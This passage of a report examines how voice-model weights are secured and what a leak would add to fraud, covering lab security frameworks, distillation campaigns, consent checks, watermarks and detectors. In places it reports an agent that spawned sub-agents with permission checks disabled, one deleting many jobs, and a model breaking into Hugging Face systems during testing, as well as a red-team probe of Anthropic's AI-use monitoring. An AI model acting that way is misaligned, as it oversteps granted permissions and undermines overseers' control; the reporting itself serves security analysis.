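Anthropic's timetable for improving security is also tight. The company thinks AI could automate research as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them. The company can change these public goals. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its models' safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.

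Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has said that whether it adopts such measures may depend on what other developers do.

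In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI bases security requirements on its own capability categories. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs strong security controls, such as restricted access and several layers of defence. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

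All three companies wrote these policies for extreme dangers. A specialist voice model whose main risks are fraud or impersonation would probably not reach any of the thresholds above, so its developer could follow the same rules and still leave the weights poorly protected.

### What outsiders know about actual practice

Outsiders have to judge security mostly from what the companies publish. Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten controls from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, and rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six. Withholding the caveats is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it also prevents the public from knowing how well most of the controls work.

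Anthropic admits that neither it nor any other leading AI developer could stop a determined state. It expects the problem to get worse as it adds data centres and AI models become better at hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested. None of OpenAI's weights leaked, but the incident showed that AI systems can now carry out attacks themselves.

A theft could also undo Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5, its strongest model of mid-2026, which it offered by invitation only. According to rud.is, the more widely released Fable 5 has the same weights with more filters around them. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

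The report also describes gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with highly sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing, but an agent that had copied a file might have left no such clue.

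In early 2026, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. This is better evidence than a list of controls because someone from outside tried to get around the defences. But the test covered the monitoring of AI systems, so it does not show how well Anthropic could stop a human thief.

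### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese firms of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the firms have extracted billions of words and word fragments from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

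The firms allegedly spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud companies and resellers that hide customers' details. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They used a grey market of relay services, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional bans. If a developer blocked one route, the firms' software switched to another.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the accusation may still be correct, but DeepSeek cannot have used every model on the list to train the original versions.

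The agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and this claim has some support. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one illicit distillation case involving a model in the Fable or Mythos class. But the two accounts may not be independent, because the agencies could have got their information from Anthropic.

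The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to share what they find with other companies. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling could then get worse answers without knowing why. The advisory says the Chinese firms already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

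Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, the company trained other models on its transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

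A voice company can't protect itself this way, because its customers need the complete audio. Distillation could also be cheap. An hour of speech contains roughly 54,000 characters, so 1,000 hours would cost about $860 at Voxtral's launch price of $0.016 per 1,000 characters, if the vendor's usage limits allowed that much generation.

Rivals may have less reason to try this with voice models, since good open-weight ones are available and the internet has plenty of real speech to train on. MiniMax, one of the six accused firms, sells voice cloning, but the agencies accuse it of copying reasoning and coding abilities.

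Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it guards against distillation by checking customers more closely and making its models' answers harder to learn from. A company that strengthens its defences against distillation may therefore also need to strengthen its protection of weights.

### What the protection costs

The strongest measures slow down research. Scientists constantly change code, install software and move experimental models between machines, and this work takes longer if the network has no outside connection or a second person must approve each transfer. A finished model is easier to isolate while it runs, because it only needs to receive requests and return answers.

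In early 2026 Anthropic planned to build a small copy of its research systems to find out how much extreme security would slow its staff. By May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the project to concentrate on more basic improvements. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that such a system would also need.

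Anthropic has also had to choose between projects. Its *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research. In April it instead began work on the isolated prototype and on a way to check that answers come from the intended model. This check can detect tampering with a model, but not copying.

Some researchers want governments to share the cost of security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach RAND's highest security level. IAPS recommends public funding for neglected research and a security standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter over time. Such a standard could help companies recover some of the expense by letting them prove their security to customers and insurers.

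Past leaks support starting with the cheap measures. None of the 18 incidents since 2022 has been publicly traced to a state hacking operation. Most involved an employee, a supplier, an exposed key or a file published by mistake. Scanners, release checks and narrower access would have helped with many of these. The expensive measures may still be necessary, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

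A voice company probably couldn't justify the cost of trying to reach SL5, but some strong measures are cheaper for small models. An 8-gigabyte model fits on one graphics card, so the company can use hardware protection without having to secure the connections between many chips.

Hardware protection is also one of the few measures that can still work when customers run a model on their own servers, as Mistral allows with Voxtral 3. The developer no longer controls who enters the building or what leaves the network, but it can refuse to send the decryption key to a machine that is not running approved software.

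## Which voice-cloning controls work outside the vendor

People can misuse a voice-cloning service even when the vendor keeps its model weights secure. In January 2023 ElevenLabs released a trial version of its voice tool. Within days, 4chan users were posting clips in which cloned celebrity voices used racist, sexist and homophobic slurs, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). One clip imitated the actress Emma Watson reading Adolf Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and another imitated the broadcaster David Attenborough making racist remarks, according to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Celebrities' Deepfake Voices Abused with Malicious Intent*.

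ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, but tracing doesn't prevent the clip from being made. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reports that the company stopped free users from creating custom voices, promised a detection tool and said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content. Charging for cloning put off some pranksters and gave the company a payment record for each customer, but it didn't establish whether the person whose voice was cloned had agreed.

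### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Two years later, the non-profit organisation Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could clone a voice without permission. Its investigators took existing audio of one of their colleagues and tried to clone it with six products, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). NBC Miami reported the results and prices:

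| Product | What it required | How well that worked | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | No real barrier | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | No real barrier | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | No real barrier | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | No real barrier | Free |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Testers easily got around it | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Hard to fake without another cloning service | Free |

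Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on companies' own statements, and that some companies did not reply. These limits matter little for the main finding, because one attempt is enough to show that a service requiring only a ticked box does not check consent. The test is weaker evidence about Descript and Resemble AI, because a few attempts cannot show how often a real check fails.

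In March 2025, an impersonator could use a commercial service to clone a voice for $5 or less, so they did not need a leaked model. However, the service would also keep a record of the customer.

### Consent checks

Several vendors now ask for recorded consent instead. Google added cloning to its speech model Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS on 23 September 2026. The customer supplies a 30-second sample and a recording of the voice's owner agreeing, and Google's system checks that the two voices match before it creates the clone, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also requires a consent recording for custom voices made from a sample.

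Speechify, one of the companies that had relied on a ticked box, changed its system for developers in the same month. Until then, a developer had to give only the speaker's name and email address. Now the speaker must read aloud a phrase issued by Speechify. The company gave developers less than its usual 12 months to switch because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability", according to Speechify's *Migrating voice cloning consent*. Speechify's *Consent recordings are matched against the voice being cloned* explains that the service has since begun to refuse a correctly read phrase if the voice differs from the sample. Before that, an account holder could read the phrase on someone else's behalf. Existing clones still work, including any made without permission under the old rules.

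The choice of consent phrase also matters. *Chirp 3*, Google Cloud's documentation for another of its speech services, gives one fixed consent sentence per language, so a thief who obtained a recording of someone reading it might be able to reuse it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends a new sentence each time, recorded directly from a microphone. ElevenLabs has a similar check called Voice CAPTCHA. The user reads a newly generated script aloud, and software compares the voice with the uploaded sample.

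It is unclear how many ElevenLabs customers have to pass this check. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) lists Voice CAPTCHA among the company's safeguards but doesn't name the products that use it. The company's safety page mentions verification only for Professional Voice Cloning, a tool for making closer copies from more audio. A journalist who tried that tool in 2024 paid $22 and had to upload more than ten minutes of his speech, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. An impersonator with a short clip would be more likely to choose a quicker option.

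Hugging Face acknowledges that even asking the speaker to say a new sentence does not stop someone from faking consent with another speech system, so each good cloning model that people can run privately makes these checks less reliable at every vendor. Google, Speechify and ElevenLabs do not appear to have published how often their checks accept the wrong person.

Consent also covers only the voice, so once Google has created a clone, the customer can use it for new scripts without asking the speaker again. According to Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the company deletes a saved voice after a year without use, and a temporary voice key expires after seven days. These limits don't apply to a clone on a private computer.

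Someone running a model privately can leave out the consent gate. But many users of open-weight models are honest businesses offering an app to customers. Hugging Face published its consent gate for developers like these, who have a reason to include it because strangers could otherwise use their app for fraud.

### Blocked voices

ElevenLabs compares uploaded samples with a list it calls No Go Voices, which is meant to cover public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. If it finds a match, it blocks the clone. Depending on the case, it may also warn the user, ban the account or cooperate with the authorities, according to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*

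ElevenLabs introduced the list after someone used its tools to imitate President Biden. Journalists then tested it by trying to clone Biden's voice, and the service produced a usable copy, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. They tested an early version, and ElevenLabs says it has kept refining the list, including before elections. Outsiders do not seem to have published a newer test.

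Any system like this needs a threshold for how similar two voices must be to count as a match. A lower threshold blocks more imitations but also turns away more customers who happen to sound like a celebrity. The list also doesn't protect people who aren't famous. A vendor could invite everyone to register their voice, but people would have to register with each vendor separately, and every register would be another collection of voice data that someone could steal.

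Like the vendor's other server checks, the list has no effect on a private copy.

### Accounts, suspension and the Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election. The case shows that a vendor's records can help an investigation, but that much of the work happens outside the vendor.

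Bloomberg's reporters obtained a copy of the call the next day and ran it through ElevenLabs' public classifier, which put the chance that it came from the company's tools at 2%. Murphy and colleagues report that researchers at Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed background noise and silence from the recording and split the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, about 39 seconds in all. The researchers compared these with samples from more than 100 speech systems and concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When the reporters ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the ElevenLabs classifier, the score rose to 84%.

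Pindrop could identify the product but not the customer. ElevenLabs traced the recording to an account and suspended that account, according to a person familiar with the matter, but the primary was already over by then. Customers had to pay for cloning by credit card, so ElevenLabs probably also had billing details, but it was unclear whether the company gave them to the authorities.

Investigators followed the audio and also traced the calls through telephone companies to Life Corporation, a Texas firm. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, later told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer admitted he was behind the calls. The voice-cloning account could have led investigators to Carpenter, but it would not by itself have revealed who hired him.

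The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for making the calls appear to come from someone else's number. That would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and vouched for the false number, agreed to pay $1 million.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was meaningless because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. The verdict did not cancel the FCC's fine, which was based on separate telephone rules.

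With a private copy of a cloning model, Carpenter could have made the same recording, and the investigation would have lost only some of its steps:

| Step | Who took it | With a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the voice as synthetic | Pindrop and others | Possible, but harder if the model is unfamiliar |
| Linking the voice to a product | Pindrop | Possible with samples from the same model, but would not point to a user |
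| Finding the account | ElevenLabs | Impossible |
| Suspending the account | ElevenLabs | Impossible |
| Tracing the calls | Telephone companies and investigators | Unchanged |
| Imposing fines | The FCC | Unchanged |
| Bringing criminal charges | New Hampshire | Unchanged |

Suspension would have been more useful against someone who planned to make many fakes from one account. It also depends on somebody noticing the abuse. At the time of the robocall, ElevenLabs had about 40 employees, five of whom worked on moderation, and customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in 12 months. Listening full time, the five moderators could have heard about 1% of it. The company now uses software to block some content before it is generated.

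### Watermarks

ElevenLabs' main watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. In June 2026, the company began adding it to speech generated by free users and through some paid features. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a plan to extend it to all customers and audio products during July. Audio that ElevenLabs generated before June doesn't carry the watermark, so it cannot help identify older fakes made with the company's tools.

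Controls on newer audio have gaps too. ElevenLabs also sells access to other companies' models and generally does not watermark their output, according to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*. Google says it puts its SynthID watermark in every clip from its Gemini audio models. For cloned voices, it says it also adds a signed record of the file's origin, using the C2PA industry standard. That record is attached to the file rather than embedded in the sound, so someone who hears the clip over the telephone does not receive it.

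ElevenLabs and Google use the same watermarking technology, but neither can check the other's audio. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Google's tools cannot yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks, and ElevenLabs' detector finds only its own. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says the check in the Gemini assistant covers only content from Google's tools. A journalist with a suspicious recording would have to try one detector after another. If they all found nothing, the recording could still have come from a vendor that doesn't watermark its audio or from a private model.

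Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. He says the company's tests showed a high detection rate and few false alarms, but he gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether "high" means 90% or 99.9%, or how damaged the test recordings were.

In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) independently tested nine other watermarking schemes on three public datasets. They altered the recordings in 22 ways, some with several settings, for a total of 109 tests, and no scheme withstood all of them. A watermark that fails a few severe tests may still survive ordinary sharing online, but the results suggest that a determined person can usually defeat one.

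Kyutai got a similar result in early tests, which helped persuade it to withhold its voice encoder instead of adding a watermark. A single ordinary processing step removed the watermark from every existing speech system it tested. Kyutai did not list those systems, and its result may not apply to the version of SynthID that ElevenLabs adopted a year later. Kyutai also decided against a watermark because users of an open model can turn it off.

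A watermark can also cause a real recording to be mistaken for a fake. Tests of AudioSeal, an open-source watermark from Meta, showed that a genuine human recording could be made to score like a marked one. A politician caught on tape could exploit this kind of flaw to discredit the recording. Fletcher says nobody can copy SynthID onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate, which would prevent this if his claim holds up under outside testing.

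### Detectors of synthetic speech

ElevenLabs reports that, on unmodified audio, its public classifier flags 80% of clips made by its own models (recall), and that 99% of the clips it flags really came from those models (precision). The classifier therefore misses one in five ElevenLabs clips even in these favourable conditions.

The precision figure depends heavily on how many fakes are in the test. ElevenLabs does not give the mix, but suppose half the clips came from its tools. To reach 99% precision, the classifier must have wrongly flagged a share f of the other clips, where

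0.8 / (0.8 + f) = 0.99, so f ≈ 0.8%

Now suppose a newsroom runs the same classifier on recordings of which only 1% came from ElevenLabs. Its precision would be

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.008) ≈ 50%

Half of the software's warnings would be wrong, even though it had not changed. A warning is a good reason to examine a recording more closely, but not enough evidence to call the recording fake.

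Real recordings are also harder to classify than test files. ElevenLabs' classifier gave the Biden call a score of 2% and the cleaned version 84%. A moderator on the company's support channel explained that the tool needed the original file, which is rarely available for a telephone call. The company has presumably improved the classifier since, but its published accuracy still applies only to unmodified audio.

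Detectors do worse still on speech from unfamiliar models. Researchers often compare detectors by equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. RawNet2, a widely studied detector, had an equal error rate of about 3% on the standard laboratory dataset ASVspoof 2019. On In-the-Wild, a 2022 collection of 38 hours of real and fake speech from 58 politicians and celebrities, its rate was about 34%, compared with 50% for guessing.

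A newer dataset, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains 56.5 hours of audio that circulated in 2024, in many languages and from many websites. Leading open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A fall of that size would bring even a nearly perfect detector down to about 0.5. Commercial detectors and detectors trained further on the new recordings did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

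These datasets are at least two years old, and both the detectors and the voice models have changed since. The improvement after further training is probably the more lasting result, because it means defenders need samples from the models people are using. If a stolen model becomes public, detection companies can run it and generate as many samples as they need, but if the thief keeps it secret, the vendor may be the only defender with good samples. Fine-tuning may also change the sound enough to make a detector trained on the original less reliable.

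### Protections that do not depend on the vendor

Banks can stop treating a voice as proof of identity. In 2023 a Vice reporter used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his bank account, according to *AI cloned voices take over YouTube, Twitch and Spotify*. A consent check would not have prevented this, because he had the right to clone his own voice. OpenAI recommended in March 2024 that banks phase out voice authentication. Some still used it in July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that this terrified him.

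Instead of verifying customers by voice, a bank can ask them to approve a login in its app or use a physical security key. A cloned voice is then useless for the login itself, whichever model produced it. A caller may still persuade an employee to reset the account, so the bank needs equally strong checks for lost phones and forgotten passwords. Banks can also use a cloned-voice detector to decide which calls need an extra check, where a false alarm delays a customer by a minute or two.

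Telephone rules apply to the call, not the software. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as artificial voices under existing law, as Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* notes, so callers generally need the recipient's permission to use one. Criminals will ignore the rule, but telephone companies can trace and block their calls, and Lingo's payment gives other carriers a reason to check who is calling. Tracing and blocking work best against thousands of identical calls. A fraudster who makes one call from abroad with a prepaid phone is much harder to find.

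Social networks and video sites can remove a fake whichever tool made it. YouTube, for example, lets people request the removal of AI-generated content that imitates their voice. Once a site has identified one copy, it can search for others by their sound, much as it searches for copyrighted songs. But somebody usually has to find and report the first copy, and by then many people may have heard it. The US Take It Down Act requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover audio-only fakes. Social networks and video sites also cannot detect a fake voice in an ordinary telephone call.

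The simplest defence against a fake call from a relative or manager is to hang up and call back on a number already known to be correct. A company can require this callback and a second approver before anyone changes a supplier's bank details or sends a large payment. Calling back works equally well against a clone from a commercial service, a clone from a stolen model and a talented human mimic, because it does not depend on how the voice sounds.

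A question that only the real person could answer can also verify a caller's identity. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone imitating the company's CEO, Benedetto Vigna. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up. Families can agree on a secret word, though they have to remember it under stress.

Fraudsters try to prevent such checks by claiming that there is no time or that the person's phone is broken. A company can counter this with a rule that allows no exceptions for urgent requests, even from the chief executive, but a frightened parent has no such rule. Calling back can also fail if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone number, and it doesn't help voters who hear a fake recording of a president, because they can't call him to check.

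## How much misuse a leaked voice model would add

A fraudster who wants to imitate someone's daughter or boss doesn't need a stolen model, because anyone can download one that clones voices. Much of the harm that people might do with a leaked model would therefore happen anyway. The leak is responsible only for the difference:

added risk = harm with the leak − harm without it

Suppose criminals would steal $10 million a year using public models, and $11 million a year after a leak. The leak adds $1 million, even if they use the leaked model for every theft.

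The amount criminals make from voice fraud depends on how many frauds they attempt, how often they succeed and how much each success earns them. A leaked model can increase that amount only if it does something public models can't, or does the same things better or more cheaply.

### How good the public models are

Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, published in January 2026, is an obvious substitute for a stolen model. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says it was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech. The model speaks ten languages and needs three seconds of audio to clone a voice, and its licence lets anyone use it commercially. In *TTS doesn't suck anymore*, written after the release, the blogger duarteocarmo took back a six-month-old complaint about the quality of open speech models.

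In Alibaba's own tests, a version with 1.7 billion weights imitated speakers more closely than ElevenLabs and MiniMax models in all ten languages. In English it scored 0.775 for similarity, against 0.613 for ElevenLabs and 0.756 for MiniMax. But the ElevenLabs model, Multilingual v2, dates from August 2023 and was more than two years old at the time of the comparison.

Mistral's comparison has a similar weakness. Its 68.4% preference score for Voxtral's clones came from a test against Flash v2.5, a fast ElevenLabs model from December 2024. Software rated Voxtral's clones as closer to the speaker than those of the newer ElevenLabs v3. Listeners compared these two models only in preset voices, and preferred Voxtral in 51% to 55% of cases. They preferred it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS in only 35% to 37%. *Voxtral TTS* also reports that the cloning result varied widely by language, from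 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. Mistral used only two speakers per language, so one hard-to-imitate voice could have changed a language's score considerably. Outsiders can't reproduce these clones with the published files, which lack the voice encoder.

Fraudsters often have to work from poor recordings, such as a voicemail message. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a report on a later Alibaba model, includes a test with distorted, telephone-like samples. The older Qwen3-TTS scored 70.6 for similarity, slightly above the 68.3 of MiniMax's commercial Speech 2.8 HD. It got more words wrong (2.9% compared with 1.3%), but a criminal could listen to the result and regenerate any sentence that contained a mistake.

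### What the independent rankings measure

The testing company Artificial Analysis plays people two clips of the same text without naming the models, and asks which sounds more natural. It converts the votes into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. A model with d more points than its opponent should win this share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table shows some early August 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. The last column shows the formula's result for a contest against ElevenLabs v3.

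| Model | Public weights | Score | Expected votes against ElevenLabs v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify Simba 3.2 | No | 1,229 | 58% |
| Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | No | 1,227 | 58% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | No | 1,173 | – |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Yes | 1,123 | 43% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | No | 1,081 | 37% |
| Voxtral TTS | Yes, without the encoder | 1,070 | 36% |
| VibeVoice, smaller version | Yes | 967 | 23% |
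| Qwen3-TTS | Yes | 915 | 18% |

Commercial models clearly sounded more natural than models with public weights, the best of which, Fish Audio S2 Pro, came 20th. Voxtral and Flash v2.5 did about equally well, although Mistral's own test of preset voices had favoured Voxtral by 58.3%.

Qwen3-TTS came 81st of 92 in Artificial Analysis' comparison, despite its high similarity scores in Alibaba's tests. Both results can be right, since a clone can match a voice but have an unnatural rhythm. The comparison may also have been harder for open models. *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, explains that commercial models usually speak in their vendors' own voices, while open models without presets have to imitate recordings of professional actors.

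Artificial Analysis also runs a ranking in which every model clones the same recordings, eight of them in English. Using the same recordings makes the ranking fairer, but it is meant to compare qualities such as naturalness, pronunciation and pacing, so a model could do well without sounding much like the person in the recording. Cartesia's Sonic-3.6, a commercial model, led both rankings in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*.

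Commercial vendors have since released stronger models. Magic Hour's *Text to Speech Model Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's collection of rankings dated 2 December, includes scores from Design Arena, another voting site. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS scored 1,490 there and ElevenLabs v4 scored 1,358, while the March version of Voxtral scored 994 and Chatterbox, an open-weight model from Resemble AI, scored 932. These scores don't cover voice cloning either.

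People use open models despite their lower scores. On Magic Hour's site, Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox and the smaller VibeVoice handled 54% of the 613,422 jobs the company counted in 2026. Some customers may have chosen them because they were cheap, but the speech was evidently good enough for many purposes.

### Whether listeners notice a clone

Naturalness matters less to a fraudster than whether the victim believes the voice. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the largest recent experiment on this, collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and the clones were made with Sonic 3, an earlier Cartesia model.

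| What the listener heard | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 27% |

Listeners took the clone for a different person 41% of the time, but they also rejected a second genuine recording 31% of the time. The clone was therefore recognized as the speaker only ten percentage points less often than the genuine recording. The test was demanding, because the two different people in a pair always had the same gender and came from the same age and accent group.

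In about four-fifths of the trials, the listener could not name the speaker in the first recording. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, so she might notice more. But she would not hear a genuine recording two seconds before the fake one, and she might be too frightened to listen carefully.

Clones seemed more convincing in an earlier experiment by Barrington and colleagues in 2025. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that participants matched a commercial clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. The survey also describes a large online study in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted 73% of fakes. These studies used different clones and questions, so the lower figure from Tang and Groh doesn't mean that cloning got worse in 2026.

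*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of open models. Three listeners heard a real clip from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and had to pick the real one. A perfect clone would fool them half the time. Qwen3-TTS fooled them in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on which of its two cloning methods the researchers used. Chatterbox fooled them in 9%, XTTS-v2 in 6% and F5-TTS in 1%.

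Qwen3-TTS was therefore far better than its open rivals, but the listeners could still detect its clones in a direct comparison. They said the clones lacked background sounds and breathing, kept too steady a pace and often sounded emotionally flat. A bad phone line would hide some of this, and a criminal could add background noise. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three listeners, all from the same workplace.

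These results suggest a rough upper limit on what better quality could add. If a leaked model were perfect, listeners in this test would choose its clones 50% of the time instead of 36%, or about 1.4 times as often. The ratio could differ on the telephone. Neither study played the best commercial clones and the best open ones to the same listeners. That comparison would be the most useful experiment for judging the effect of a leak.

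Many frauds don't require a particular person's voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls on topics such as bank fraud, tax and prizes. Half used stock voices from the vendor PlayHT and half used human speakers reading the same scripts. Participants correctly identified 37.5% of the clips, when guessing would have given 50%. Most of them labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI.

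A score below 50% suggests that the recordings misled people, not just that the task was hard. The human clips came from only two speakers, who may have sounded stiff when reading hesitations such as "um" from a script, so the result is too narrow to show that people generally do worse than chance. It does show that a scammer pretending to call from a bank can use a stock voice, so a leaked cloning model would add nothing to that kind of fraud.

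### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land gives totals of about 1 million complaints and $20.9 billion for all internet crime, so complaints mentioning AI made up about 2% of cases and 4% of losses. Scammers often target people over 60 with family-emergency calls, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

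Little of this money was lost to scams that cloned a relative's voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the same figures, attributes $19 million to romance and similar scams and just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related losses, to "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a family member in trouble.

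The true figure could be much higher or somewhat lower. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not realise that the voice was synthetic. Cases where a boss's cloned voice tricks an employee into making a payment may be counted in a different category. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low. But criminals pretended to be distressed grandchildren before voice cloning existed, and a victim who has read about cloning may blame it for a call from a human impersonator.

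The published totals also don't show which tool the criminal used, so investigators could not use them to divide losses between ElevenLabs, Qwen3-TTS and a stolen model. The FBI's AI category includes fake profiles, identity documents and videos as well as voices, and even a complaint about a cloned voice rarely identifies the model.

Underreporting greatly affects any estimate. If a leak made distress scams 10% more successful, it would add about $0.5 million a year to reported losses. If only one victim in 50 reported the crime, the real increase would be $25 million. A rise in fraud after a leak would also be weak evidence that the leak caused it. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, a year with no known leak from a commercial voice-cloning vendor.

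### The argument that a leak would add little

People who expect little extra harm can point to the free and low-priced tools already available. When Qwen3-TTS came out, Willison cloned his own voice with it and warned that cloning was now "available to anyone with a GPU", or graphics card. Someone without a graphics card could pay a commercial service $5 or less in a 2025 Consumer Reports test. A criminal who wants to stay out of a vendor's records can already use a public model.

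A stolen model would also be less convenient than a public one such as Qwen3-TTS, which is legal to download and comes with instructions. Websites would remove copies of the stolen model when the vendor complained, buyers might get malware instead, and volunteers would have less reason to maintain it.

A leaked model's advantage in quality over open models might not last long. In the Artificial Analysis ranking, the open model Fish Audio S2 Pro, released in March 2026, scored about the same as the best commercial model from October 2025. If open models continued to trail by about five months, the extra harm from a leak would come mostly in the first half-year, before criminals could get an equally good open model. However, the newest commercial models may have widened the gap, and one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

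This argument works well for the most common uses of voice cloning, such as a short English phone call or a fake celebrity clip. It is weaker where a company has something that the public models lack.

### What a leaked system could still offer

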